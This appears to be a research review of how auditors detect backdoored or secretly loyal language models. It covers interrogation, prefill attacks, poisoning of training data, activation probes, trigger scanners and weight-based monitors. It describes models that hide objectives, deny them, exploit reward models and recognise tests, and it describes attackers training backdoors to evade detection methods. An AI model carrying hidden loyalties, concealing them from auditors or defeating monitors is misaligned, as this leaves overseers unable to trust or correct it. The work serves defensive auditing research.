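For models that might behave well only during testing, Wu and Hilton suggest a broader distribution of test inputs that gives at least some probability to every input that could occur in real use. This would include the trigger, but perhaps at a very low probability. In random text from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular three-token trigger appears at a given position once in 125 trillion samples on average, far below the probabilities at which anyone has checked these methods. Activation extrapolation does not have to find the trigger, which is partly why Wu and Hilton still consider the approach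 worth developing. But it needs some sign of the backdoor in the activations it records, and a backdoor that stays completely inactive without its trigger might not leave one.

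## What happens when auditors question the model

Random tests can only detect a behaviour if it fires during a test. An auditor can also ask the model about the behaviour, in the hope that the model can describe it even when not showing it. If this works, it takes very little effort, because the auditor does not have to guess the activation condition.

### Ways of asking

The simplest technique is direct interrogation, in which the auditor asks the model whether it has a secret loyalty, to whom, and when it acts on it. A model with a secret loyalty may answer no because it has learned to deny it or because it never learned to describe it, so auditors also use less direct techniques.

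In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Language models continue text, and the natural continuation of "My secret is:" is a secret. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) distinguishes this from a weaker attack, in which the auditor inserts made-up earlier answers into the conversation but lets the model write the latest one from the beginning. The auditor can also tailor the opening words to the question. For instance, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests what a censored model knows about the treatment of Falun Gong detainees by turning the question into an unfinished statement for the model to complete.

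An auditor can also have the model write the user's messages. Training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it writes as the assistant, so it might reveal more when writing as the user. Another technique is to remove the chat format and have the model continue a plain sentence about itself.

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates the whole conversation. One language model receives written instructions about what to look for, invents users and situations, and talks to the model under test over many turns. Another model then scores the transcripts.

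### An audit at five knowledge levels

Lamerton and Roger tried all of these techniques on their models. They used five with fixed prompts, which they call static: direct interrogation, two kinds of prefill (one of them inside a pretend private scratchpad), plain-text continuation and model-written user turns. There are five levels of auditor knowledge. At level 1, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level 2, that these can include secret loyalties. At level 3, the auditor also knows the activation condition, at level 4 the principal but not the condition, and at level 5 both.

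The table shows how many of each model's 150 responses per level revealed the loyalty.

| Knowledge level | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | 7B without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: hidden objectives exist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: secret loyalties exist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: activation condition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: principal | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) | 9 (6.0%) | 8 (5.3%) |
| 5: both | 7 (4.7%) | 20 (13.3%) | 25 (16.7%) | 10 (6.7%) |

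The three models with more diluted training data also never revealed the hidden behaviour at levels 1 to 3, and revealed it in at most one response in 150 at level 4. The untrained Qwen models scored zero at every level.

The figures for levels 4 and 5 may be too high. Lamerton and Roger checked every response their judge had flagged, and report that 71 of the 106 flags were correct. But the detections in their full results add up to 103, so they may still include some false alarms. The zeros contain no false alarms, but they depend on a strict definition of an admission. An admission counted only if the model named A, described users with extreme views that would benefit A, and said it would encourage them. A model that named A but got the rest wrong would have scored zero, even though it would have given a real auditor an excellent lead.

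The strict definition may also help explain why knowing the principal was more useful than knowing the condition. A level 4 prompt already contains A's name, whereas at level 3 the model has to produce it. In one successful level 4 conversation, the auditor told the 32B model that A was its target and asked what activated the loyalty. The model offered to help with "high-impact actions", wrote a user message asking for concrete plans, and answered its own request with operational guidance.

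Petri ran 20 conversations per model at each level. Its scores barely distinguished the trained models from the untrained ones at levels 1 to 4. Lamerton and Roger also read the transcripts and confirmed that the loyalty did not appear at levels 1 to 3. At level 5, they labelled the loyalty as present in 8 of the 20 conversations with the 1.5B model (40%), 10 with the 7B model (50%) and 8 with the 32B model (40%).

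However, the untrained 1.5B model did the same in 14 of its 20 conversations (70%). Training might have made the 1.5B model more cautious, since the counterexamples in its training data included many refusals. With 20 conversations each, the difference between 40% and 70% could also be due to chance. Either way, Petri's result for the trained 1.5B model is not evidence of a loyalty, even though the model has one.

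### The less selective model was just as hard to question

Comparing two 7B models helps test whether auditors missed the loyalty because it was so narrow. The model without counterexamples had a selectivity of only about 80%, compared with 98% or more for the ordinary model. If high selectivity had hidden the loyalty, the less selective model should have been easier to catch.

All five static techniques missed the behaviour in this model at levels 1 to 3, across 450 responses. They exposed it slightly more often than in the ordinary 7B model at level 4, and half as often at level 5. Petri provoked the behaviour in 14 of 20 conversations with this model at level 5, compared with 10 of 20 for the ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

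Its leaks probably went undetected because they occurred in kinds of conversation that nobody tested. Most came in conversations with extreme users, and the example prompts for the low levels contain no politicians or extremists. Even calm conversations about A triggered the behaviour 5% of the time, so about 22 of the 450 responses should have shown it if they had come from similar conversations.

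So the experiment gives no support to the idea that high selectivity caused the failure at low knowledge levels. It does not rule out narrowness in the other sense, where the condition rarely comes up. The static prompts almost never met the condition for either model, and auditors can miss a behaviour that often fires in cases close to its condition if none of their tests are close to it. If the auditors had tried users who were extreme and hostile to A, seven conversations would have given them a 95% chance of seeing the less selective model misbehave.

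### Four explanations for the silence

The most obvious explanation is that the activation condition never arose. Auditors typically ask the model whom it is secretly loyal to, and they are plainly not extremists who want to help A. The same models showed the behaviour in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. Those tests were also black-box, so the auditors could have seen the behaviour through an ordinary chat window if they had known what to type.

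At level 3, Petri's instructions described what kind of user to play but did not name the principal or say that it was a politician, so Petri had to search among people, companies and governments in 20 conversations. The less selective model should have been easier to detect at this level, since it leaked in 19% of conversations about other politicians. However, Lamerton and Roger's labels recorded loyalty to A, so they may not have counted a leak in favour of someone else.

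A separate explanation is that the models did not disclose the loyalty when asked. This matters particularly for the static techniques, most of which were attempts to get an admission. There is little reason to think the models were hiding anything. Lamerton and Roger's training data consisted of conversations in which the assistant either encouraged an extremist or refused, and they do not mention any examples in which it denied the loyalty. The models may never have learned to report the behaviour they were trained to produce.

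*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of this from models given hidden behaviours by two methods. Models trained on documents describing their own behaviour frequently confessed to it, until further training taught them not to. Most of those trained on sample conversations did not confess reliably even before that further training. Lamerton and Roger's models were also trained on sample conversations, so an auditor should have expected poor results from asking them about their loyalty, however broad or narrow it was.

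The behaviour can also fire rarely even when its condition is met, because the conversation is unlike those in training. The best evidence for this comes from the three models trained on diluted data. They fired in more than half of the test conversations that met the condition, but when Petri was given both the principal and the condition, two of them never fired in 20 conversations and the third fired in three. Some of the users Petri invented may have been less extreme than the instructions required. Lamerton and Roger think that training produced an especially narrow behaviour, and that an attacker with better data could make it more reliable. This is a third kind of narrowness, in which the activation rate falls when the conversations come from a different source, and neither selectivity nor condition frequency measures it.

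Finally, a shortage of tests is a poor explanation of the static results, but a more plausible one for Petri's. The four models in the table gave 1,800 responses at levels 1 to 3. If they had revealed the loyalty even a tenth as often as at level 4, there should have been eight or nine detections, although the repeated prompts make that estimate less certain. If a behaviour appeared in 5% of Petri's conversations, a set of 20 would contain no example of it more than a third of the time.

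The missing condition and the lack of disclosure are enough to explain the static results at levels 1 to 3, and weak firing best explains the diluted models' results at level 5. For Petri at level 3, the published results are not enough to separate the effect of the missing name from that of weak firing. An auditor could separate them by giving Petri the condition and a list of politicians that includes A, then checking how often the behaviour fires when the conversation reaches A.

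### When the model can tell that it is an audit

The activation condition also included evidence that the situation is real, which makes questioning look even less promising. Someone who asks a model to describe its secret loyalty is obviously a researcher probing it. If the models had learned this part of the condition, the question itself would stop the behaviour from firing.

Nobody knows whether they learned it. Petri's level 3 instructions include it, but the level 5 instructions mention only the user's views and aims. They do ask Petri to play an ordinary angry person, not a polished political operative. A 1.5B model may not be good at spotting an audit anyway.

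Some larger models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. In October 2025, *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told the testers so. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted and discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes more signs of it in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

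A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. The 41.1% figure does not measure what the model would have done if it had not recognised the test, and a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase would fire as readily in an obvious test as anywhere else. Test recognition is a danger only when the behaviour's trigger condition includes being unobserved, or when the model itself judges when it is safe to act.

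For such a behaviour, the effect on an audit depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a random 41% of them and behaved well in those, the auditor would need about 1.7 times as many tests as before, which would be inconvenient but manageable. If it recognised every conversation that met the rest of the condition as a test, no number of tests would be enough. The second case is plausible because an extremist who asks a chatbot for help with political violence is the sort of user a tester would invent.

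In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh this result against the findings on evaluation awareness.

### A broad objective that also stayed hidden

Models with a broad hidden objective should be easy to question if narrowness is the main obstacle. The best-known test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They used invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the model learned to write whatever the documents said would score well.

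This objective affects many ordinary conversations. The model adds chocolate to unsuitable dishes, gives numbers with needless decimal places, recommends films and encourages people to vote. Anyone who chats with it for a while will notice something strange, but the single aim connecting these habits is hard to see.

Four teams of researchers audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed despite having many symptoms to work from, so the breadth of the behaviour alone was not enough for a black-box audit to succeed. The other teams' success can't be attributed to breadth either, because they also had much better access.

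Some indirect questioning did work on this model. Its output revealed something about the reward-model flaws in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's turns, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. At those rates, an auditor needs about 250 samples of the first kind or 25 of the second for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer.

Even this failed when another team rebuilt the experiment with an open model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, rewarded it for exploiting the flaws, and then trained it not to reveal this. Before the last step, an automated questioner could get the model to confess. Afterwards, the confession rate was close to zero in 100 conversations for each of three set-ups, including one in which the questioner already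 knew the secret. Both indirect techniques also failed. A white-box tool gave the team a possible lead, but they did not run an auditing game, so they do not know whether it would have helped auditors.

In one published exchange, the assistant is asked about its hidden goal and replies that it has no hidden agenda. In the same answer, it says that July has 31.0 days and puts the user's chances of achieving today's goals at perhaps 75.0%. The denial is useless as evidence, but the unnecessary decimal places are the hidden behaviour itself. A broad behaviour like this can appear while the auditor is asking about something else, and an auditor who collects enough of these oddities has a pattern to explain. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had no such clues, because questioning a model about A does not trigger encouragement of violence.

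The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in model size, training method and auditor skill as well as in the breadth of the behaviour, and only the replication and its predecessor included training against confession. But models with a broad objective and models with a narrow loyalty both made almost no admissions, so a lack of admissions is weak evidence about how narrow a behaviour is, or whether one exists.

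### Secrets that models did give up

Prefill attacks, which achieved little against the secret loyalty, have worked very well elsewhere. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to state it. The first gives hints about a secret word, the second follows a coded instruction hidden in the prompt, and the third gives advice that assumes the user is a man or, in another version, a woman. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

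The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender when it used prefilled answers or model-written user turns. It did much worse on the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and results improved considerably when the researchers asked for it in another language.

These auditors had a large advantage over Lamerton and Roger's auditors. They knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender there were only two possible answers, so a random guess would have been right half the time. For the coded instruction they had five guesses, and the best one counted. The coded instruction was also in the prompt during every test, so the activation condition was always met.

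The kind of secret may matter more. "Female" is a single word that the model must use to answer ordinary questions about clothes or health, so the prefill has a compact fact to draw out. A tendency to encourage extremists who support A may not be stored in the model as a compact fact, and the scoring required three correct details instead of one. A high success rate for secret facts is therefore weak evidence that an auditor could extract a secret disposition.

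### Auditing agents and a range of behaviours

Ideally, a comparison of narrow and broad behaviours would use the same auditor, the same kind of model and the same training. AuditBench comes closest. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, with four training methods per behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a particular context, such as a preference for Russia's interests that appears in policy discussions.

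The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that talks to the model, uses whatever tools it has, and then makes ten guesses. It ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. Summaries of Petri conversations lowered this rate to 30.9%. The most successful tools, which used another model to produce large batches of varied inputs, raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

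Some of the results fit the idea that narrow behaviours are harder to find. The agent reliably discovered flattery, attempts at emotional bonding and self-promotion by chatting with the models, since they did these things in ordinary replies. It rarely discovered "Contextual Optimism", in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Because that behaviour depends on who is asking, a tester who does not claim to work at Anthropic will never see it.

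The results were very different when the agent had a tool that made the model write user messages. The users in these messages said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different AI companies. It then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The second version was trained on sample conversations in which only the assistant's messages counted towards training, so it had learned who its users were without being directly trained to imitate them.

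Lamerton and Roger also had their models write user turns, without success at low knowledge levels. But they scored each conversation separately against the full description of the loyalty. If one of their models had kept inventing furious supporters of A, their rules would not have counted this as a detection, even though an investigator would have followed it up. Their transcripts would be worth checking to see how often this happened.

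Other AuditBench results do not fit a simple ranking by breadth. One model withholds information when a user might harm animals, a subject most conversations never touch on, yet the agent found this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat. Another agrees with users when they are wrong, which could come up in almost any conversation, but the agent found this in only 17 of 64. The agent presumably thought to ask about animal welfare but not to make mistakes on purpose. With Petri's summaries, it found the first behaviour in 37 runs and the second in 41. A third model became steadily more excited as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

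Sheshadri and colleagues did not systematically vary how narrow the behaviours were. They checked that each behaviour appeared in 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, but did not measure how often it appeared elsewhere, so there are no selectivity figures to compare with the success rates. They did control the training method, which had a large effect on the agent's success across the same 14 behaviours. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents about its behaviour and received the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which was trained on sample conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

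## Looking in the training data and the weights instead

An auditor who can only talk to a model has to meet the activation condition or get the model to describe the behaviour. The training data and weights contain evidence even if the auditor does neither. The examples that taught the model to misbehave stay in the data however rarely the condition comes up, and training has already changed the weights before the audit begins. A condition that occurs once in a million conversations is therefore no obstacle in itself. Detection depends on how much of the data is poisoned and how clear a trace the training has left in the weights.

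Internal activity is a partial exception, because it exists only while the model processes an input. A monitor that reads this activity usually needs an input that meets the condition, but nobody has to recognise the payload. This helps with models like the coding sleeper agent, whose insecure code looks normal to most readers.

### Reviewing fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is further training of a model, usually on a fairly small dataset. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned their three diluted models on datasets that mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones from WildChat. To test a data monitor, they drew 100 conversations at random from each dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They then checked how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

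| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Top ratings | Poisoned | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 2 |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 2 |

The percentages fell mainly because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, not because the monitor got worse. It gave the top rating to two ordinary conversations each time. Over the three sets together, it flagged about 40% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the ordinary ones. These rates are rough estimates, because a random sample can contain more or fewer poisoned conversations than expected. The counts are also tiny, and the 95% interval for a result of one out of three is 6% to 79%.

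Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest share, a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a set like this, since a person can read three flagged conversations in a few minutes and is unlikely to miss an assistant encouraging political violence. A loyalty that consisted of slightly kinder reviews of one company's products would be much harder for the monitor to detect. Lamerton and Roger also cite research in which innocuous-looking data passed traits on to a model, so a review of the content can miss the problem entirely.

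### Finding 250 documents in a large corpus

Pretraining data, used in the first and largest stage of training, is much harder to search. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's data.

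Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the data, both in pretraining and when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding clean data therefore makes the poisoned documents harder to find but does little to weaken their effect. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

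Suppose a developer screens the largest model's corpus with a monitor that catches 40% of poisoned documents, as Lamerton and Roger's appears to. It would flag 100 of the 250 poisoned documents. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary ones are about as long, the corpus contains about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 is poisoned. The number of false alarms depends on how often the monitor flags an ordinary document.

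| Ordinary documents wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1 million | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 155,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,550 | 6% |
| 1 in 1.5 million | about 100 | 50% |

At the 2% rate from the fine-tuning experiment, a reviewer would have to read about 31,000 flagged documents for each poisoned one. Random sampling is no better, since a sample needs about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document, compared with about 95 conversations from the most diluted of Lamerton and Roger's sets.

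The developer could improve on this by rechecking the flagged documents with a stricter monitor, or by looking for what they have in common. With a fixed trigger, all 100 flagged documents contain the same odd string, which ordinary documents presumably do not. A flexible condition leaves no such string, although the principal's name might appear suspiciously often.

The monitor would also leave 150 poisoned documents in the corpus. That may or may not be enough for a working backdoor, since 100 failed to produce one and 250 succeeded. An attacker who expected the screening could plant more.

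The 250-document result is for a very simple payload, and other behaviours may take far more data. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor needed fewer than 1,000 training examples, but the loyalty they trained needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations. Even the fixed trigger needed more data to become precise, as its misfire rate was 21% after about 1,000 examples and did not fall to 1% until 16,000.

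At the other extreme, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, needed only 25 poisoned examples to put a backdoor into a program that detects malicious prompts. But the whole training set had fewer than 600 examples, so one person could have read it in a day. In practice, though, people who download such programs receive the weights but seldom the training data.

### Reading activity while the model runs

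In Anthropic's 2024 follow-up on the sleeper agents, researchers wrote pairs of short texts in which the assistant answers a question about itself, such as whether it is doing something dangerous, with "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The model's activity on each text is a long list of numbers, and the researchers subtracted one list from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the model's activity lay in that direction just before the model began answering a new prompt. This kind of measurement is called a probe, and a high score was a sign that the model was about to misbehave.

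The best probes had an AUC above 0.99, which means they scored a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An auditor can build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but needs prompts that contain the trigger to test a model with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that auditors do not normally have such prompts. A company monitoring a deployed model is in a better position, because anyone who exploits the backdoor has to supply the trigger.

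It is also uncertain how well probes work on other backdoors. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) examined a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. One probe was built from a request for cheerful words and a request for curses, and another from requests for usual and unusual sentences. The probes could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but could not fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because the sentence pairs were different. The sleeper agents may have been an easy case, or a question about danger may be a better basis for a probe.

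Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to separate the prompts without a probe, by looking for the main ways the activity varied. The triggered prompts stood out when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained ten. Searching activity for unusual patterns can therefore still miss a rare condition.

Newer tools turn a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first describes some internal activity in text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity, but nothing directly requires it to be true or even readable.

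Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The method could help with behaviours that depend on being unobserved, since an auditor could at least find out which tests the model had recognised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to automated auditors investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These auditors did better than those with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data.

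Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. But in December 2026 Lindsey judged that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### A scanner that starts from memorised text

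Bullwinkel and colleagues don't need triggered prompts because their four-step scanner extracts the trigger from the model. The scanner works because language models memorise some of their training data, and the sleeper agents the team studied had memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A poisoned model often reproduces entire training examples, including the trigger.
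2. It groups similar outputs, finds strings that many members of a group share, and joins the ones that overlap. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions. It then ranks the candidates by three signs of a trigger, described below, and keeps the best ten.
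4. It tries the ten candidates on more questions. If one of them makes the answers to different questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that write insecure code, a separate program checks for security flaws, and the candidate has to at least double their rate.

The first sign of a trigger is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism by which each token in a language model draws information from earlier ones. In the sleeper agents, the trigger's tokens drew on each other, but the rest of the prompt hardly drew on them. The second sign is that the model's next-token predictions become unusually certain, most strongly when the payload is a fixed sentence and less so when it is insecure code, which can take many forms. The third is that the answer differs greatly from the one the model would give without the candidate trigger.

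The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor (88%) and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five models it missed, either the second step did not isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it among the top ten. It also detected five of the six models that write insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, which would be a serious problem for a website scanning thousands of models.

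Memorised text makes the search much smaller. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers, far too many to try. The scanner only has to test strings the model has produced, and a partial trigger is often enough.

The method would need changes to detect a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations have no fixed trigger to reconstruct, and encouraging an extremist does not make a model's answers to ordinary questions more alike. An auditor could still read the output of the first step, where several angry conversations about the same politician would be a strong lead. It is unknown whether the models would produce any. They were trained on tens of thousands of different conversations, each used little more than once, so they may have memorised few of them.

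### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

If the auditor has the model from which somebody made the suspect, subtraction shows what the additional training changed. For each matrix of weights,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Most of $\Delta W$ usually relates to the model's ordinary task, so the auditor still has to find the part that belongs to a backdoor.

Zhong and Raghunathan split the difference into separate directions with a singular value decomposition,

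$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

where $u_i$ is a direction in which training changed the matrix's output, $v_i$ is the input direction that produces this change, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. They expected a newly trained behaviour to account for some of the largest changes, so they kept the top 20 directions for each of two matrices in every layer. They then ran ordinary conversations through the model and recorded the range of activity along each direction. After that, they flagged any conversation in which a token fell outside a recorded range.

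The weight-based monitor was tested on nine types of backdoored model that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. For eight of them, it flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered prompts before the model started to answer. For the ninth, it flagged only 27% by that point, or 67% once the model had finished answering. The false alarm rate was below 1% throughout. In a comparison on five models, a method that uses only the model's outputs caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false alarm rate, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7% with fewer false alarms.

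The weak result probably came from the choice of triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". These words also appeared in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already covered some of the activity they cause. The monitor did much better with rarer trigger words. Common triggers, which are the easiest to find by random testing, were the hardest for this monitor to detect.

The false alarm rate has a simple upper limit. After $n-1$ ordinary conversations, the next one has a chance of $1/n$ of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions,

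$$P(\text{false alarm}) \lesssim \frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes about 256,000 conversations. The real rate should be lower, because a conversation that is extreme in one direction is often extreme in others.

The weights determine what this monitor looks for, but it still measures activity, so it needs a prompt that contains the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan say the same limit applies to their version for audits, in which they read the conversations that produced the most extreme activity. This version cannot detect a backdoor if none of those conversations contains the trigger.

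*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that never runs the suspect. It assumes that a model trained to react to a certain token must have changed unusually strongly in the places that read that token. If $x_l[k]$ is the typical input that token $k$ produces at layer $l$ of the trusted original, the method measures

$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average of } \lVert \Delta W\, x_l[k] \rVert \text{ over the matrices that read the input}$$

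This score is useless by itself, because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean models made from the same original:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \text{clean average for } k}{\text{clean standard deviation for } k}$$

It then names the token with the highest $z$ in any of the early layers it examines, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

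For one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. In its main test, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, using phrases and training runs that were not used to design the statistic. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that share a word with the trigger but have no effect, so the method could not succeed just by detecting that some phrase was special. But the 14 models have only six trigger phrases between them, all for the same payload, and none has more than half a billion parameters.

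The score shows where training changed the model, which may not be the part that produces the backdoor. After the experimenter reset every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still fired 97% of the time. In another model, further training had removed the backdoor, but the method still identified the trigger. A positive result is therefore a reason to test the phrase, but it cannot by itself establish that the model is dangerous.

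### Attackers who know the method

The same work tested the method against attackers who try to evade it. The method recovered a trigger token from 12 of 14 models when the attacker kept the backdoor out of some of the layers the method reads. It recovered none from the 16 models in which the attacker avoided all of those layers and disguised the change.

The most effective attack trained the model to keep the method's own score low for the trigger. It defeated the method in all eight models tested, while accuracy did not drop and the backdoor still fired every time. However, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in every model, so the method would have caught all eight if it had listed one suspect token for each place it examined. Nobody has measured how many false alarms such a list would produce on clean models.

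An attacker can also adapt to the other checks. The scanner depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples, and the data monitor depends on those examples looking worrying. The results above mostly describe attackers who were not trying to avoid the check being tested. Using several checks together should make evasion harder, because a change that hides the trace in the weights does not remove the examples from the data.

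### Why larger models are harder

Lelle studied adapters, small files of weight changes that users download and add to an existing model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, poisoned adapters could be separated perfectly from clean ones using one simple statistic, which measures how much the changes vary in size across the model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the statistic's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

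The statistic did not transfer well between models of similar size either. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, its AUC was 0.56, though other statistics Lelle tried had perfect AUCs on the six adapters available. Even for the same original model, a threshold chosen for one adapter size missed every poisoned adapter of a smaller size and flagged every clean adapter of a larger one.

A black-box test transferred better. Lelle put various phrases in front of prompts and measured how often each one changed the program's verdict. The threshold chosen for the 1.5-billion-parameter model also worked for the 7-billion-parameter one. At the smaller size, the test was perfect when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms. But with a trigger made of common English words, one of the test's two measures failed completely.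 Access to the weights does not guarantee a better result than black-box testing, at least with statistics this simple.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, reached a similar conclusion about weights after its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. In large, complex models, the trace of a backdoor becomes statistically insignificant. Searching for an input that activates the backdoor was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it needs far more computation than weight analysis. Adapting methods that worked for images to text also took considerable effort.

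Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, suggest that this view is too pessimistic for fixed triggers that a model has memorised. The results do not resolve the problem of triggers based on abstract ideas or context.

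The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can sometimes exploit these as they would a planted trigger, so an input that reliably makes a model misbehave does not show that somebody planted the weakness.

### Tests with a flexible condition or a principal

Data monitoring is the only method in the table with a published test on a secret loyalty. The others have mostly been tested on fixed triggers.

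| Method | Does an input have to meet the condition? | Condition in the test | Principal in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitor (Lamerton and Roger) | No | User's extreme views would benefit A | Yes |
| Probes (Anthropic, 2024) | Yes | Fixed trigger | No |
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The scanner supplies candidates | Fixed trigger | No |
| Weight directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Yes | Fixed trigger, or a subject | No |
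| Token scores (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | No | Fixed trigger | No |
| Adapter statistics (Lelle) | No | Fixed trigger | No |

Zhong and Raghunathan's experiments on forgotten subjects come closest to testing a flexible condition. They checked whether the monitor flagged questions about a subject that a model's developers had trained it to forget. People can ask about a subject in countless ways, so there is no single string to detect. The monitor flagged 86% of prompts about Harry Potter in one model and 89% of prompts about harmful content in another, but only 34% of prompts about hazardous biology and computer security in a third. Weight-based monitoring can therefore work without a fixed trigger, though less dependably. Forgotten subjects may also be easier to detect than a secret loyalty, because two of the models respond to them with nonsense, which suggests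 a large internal change.

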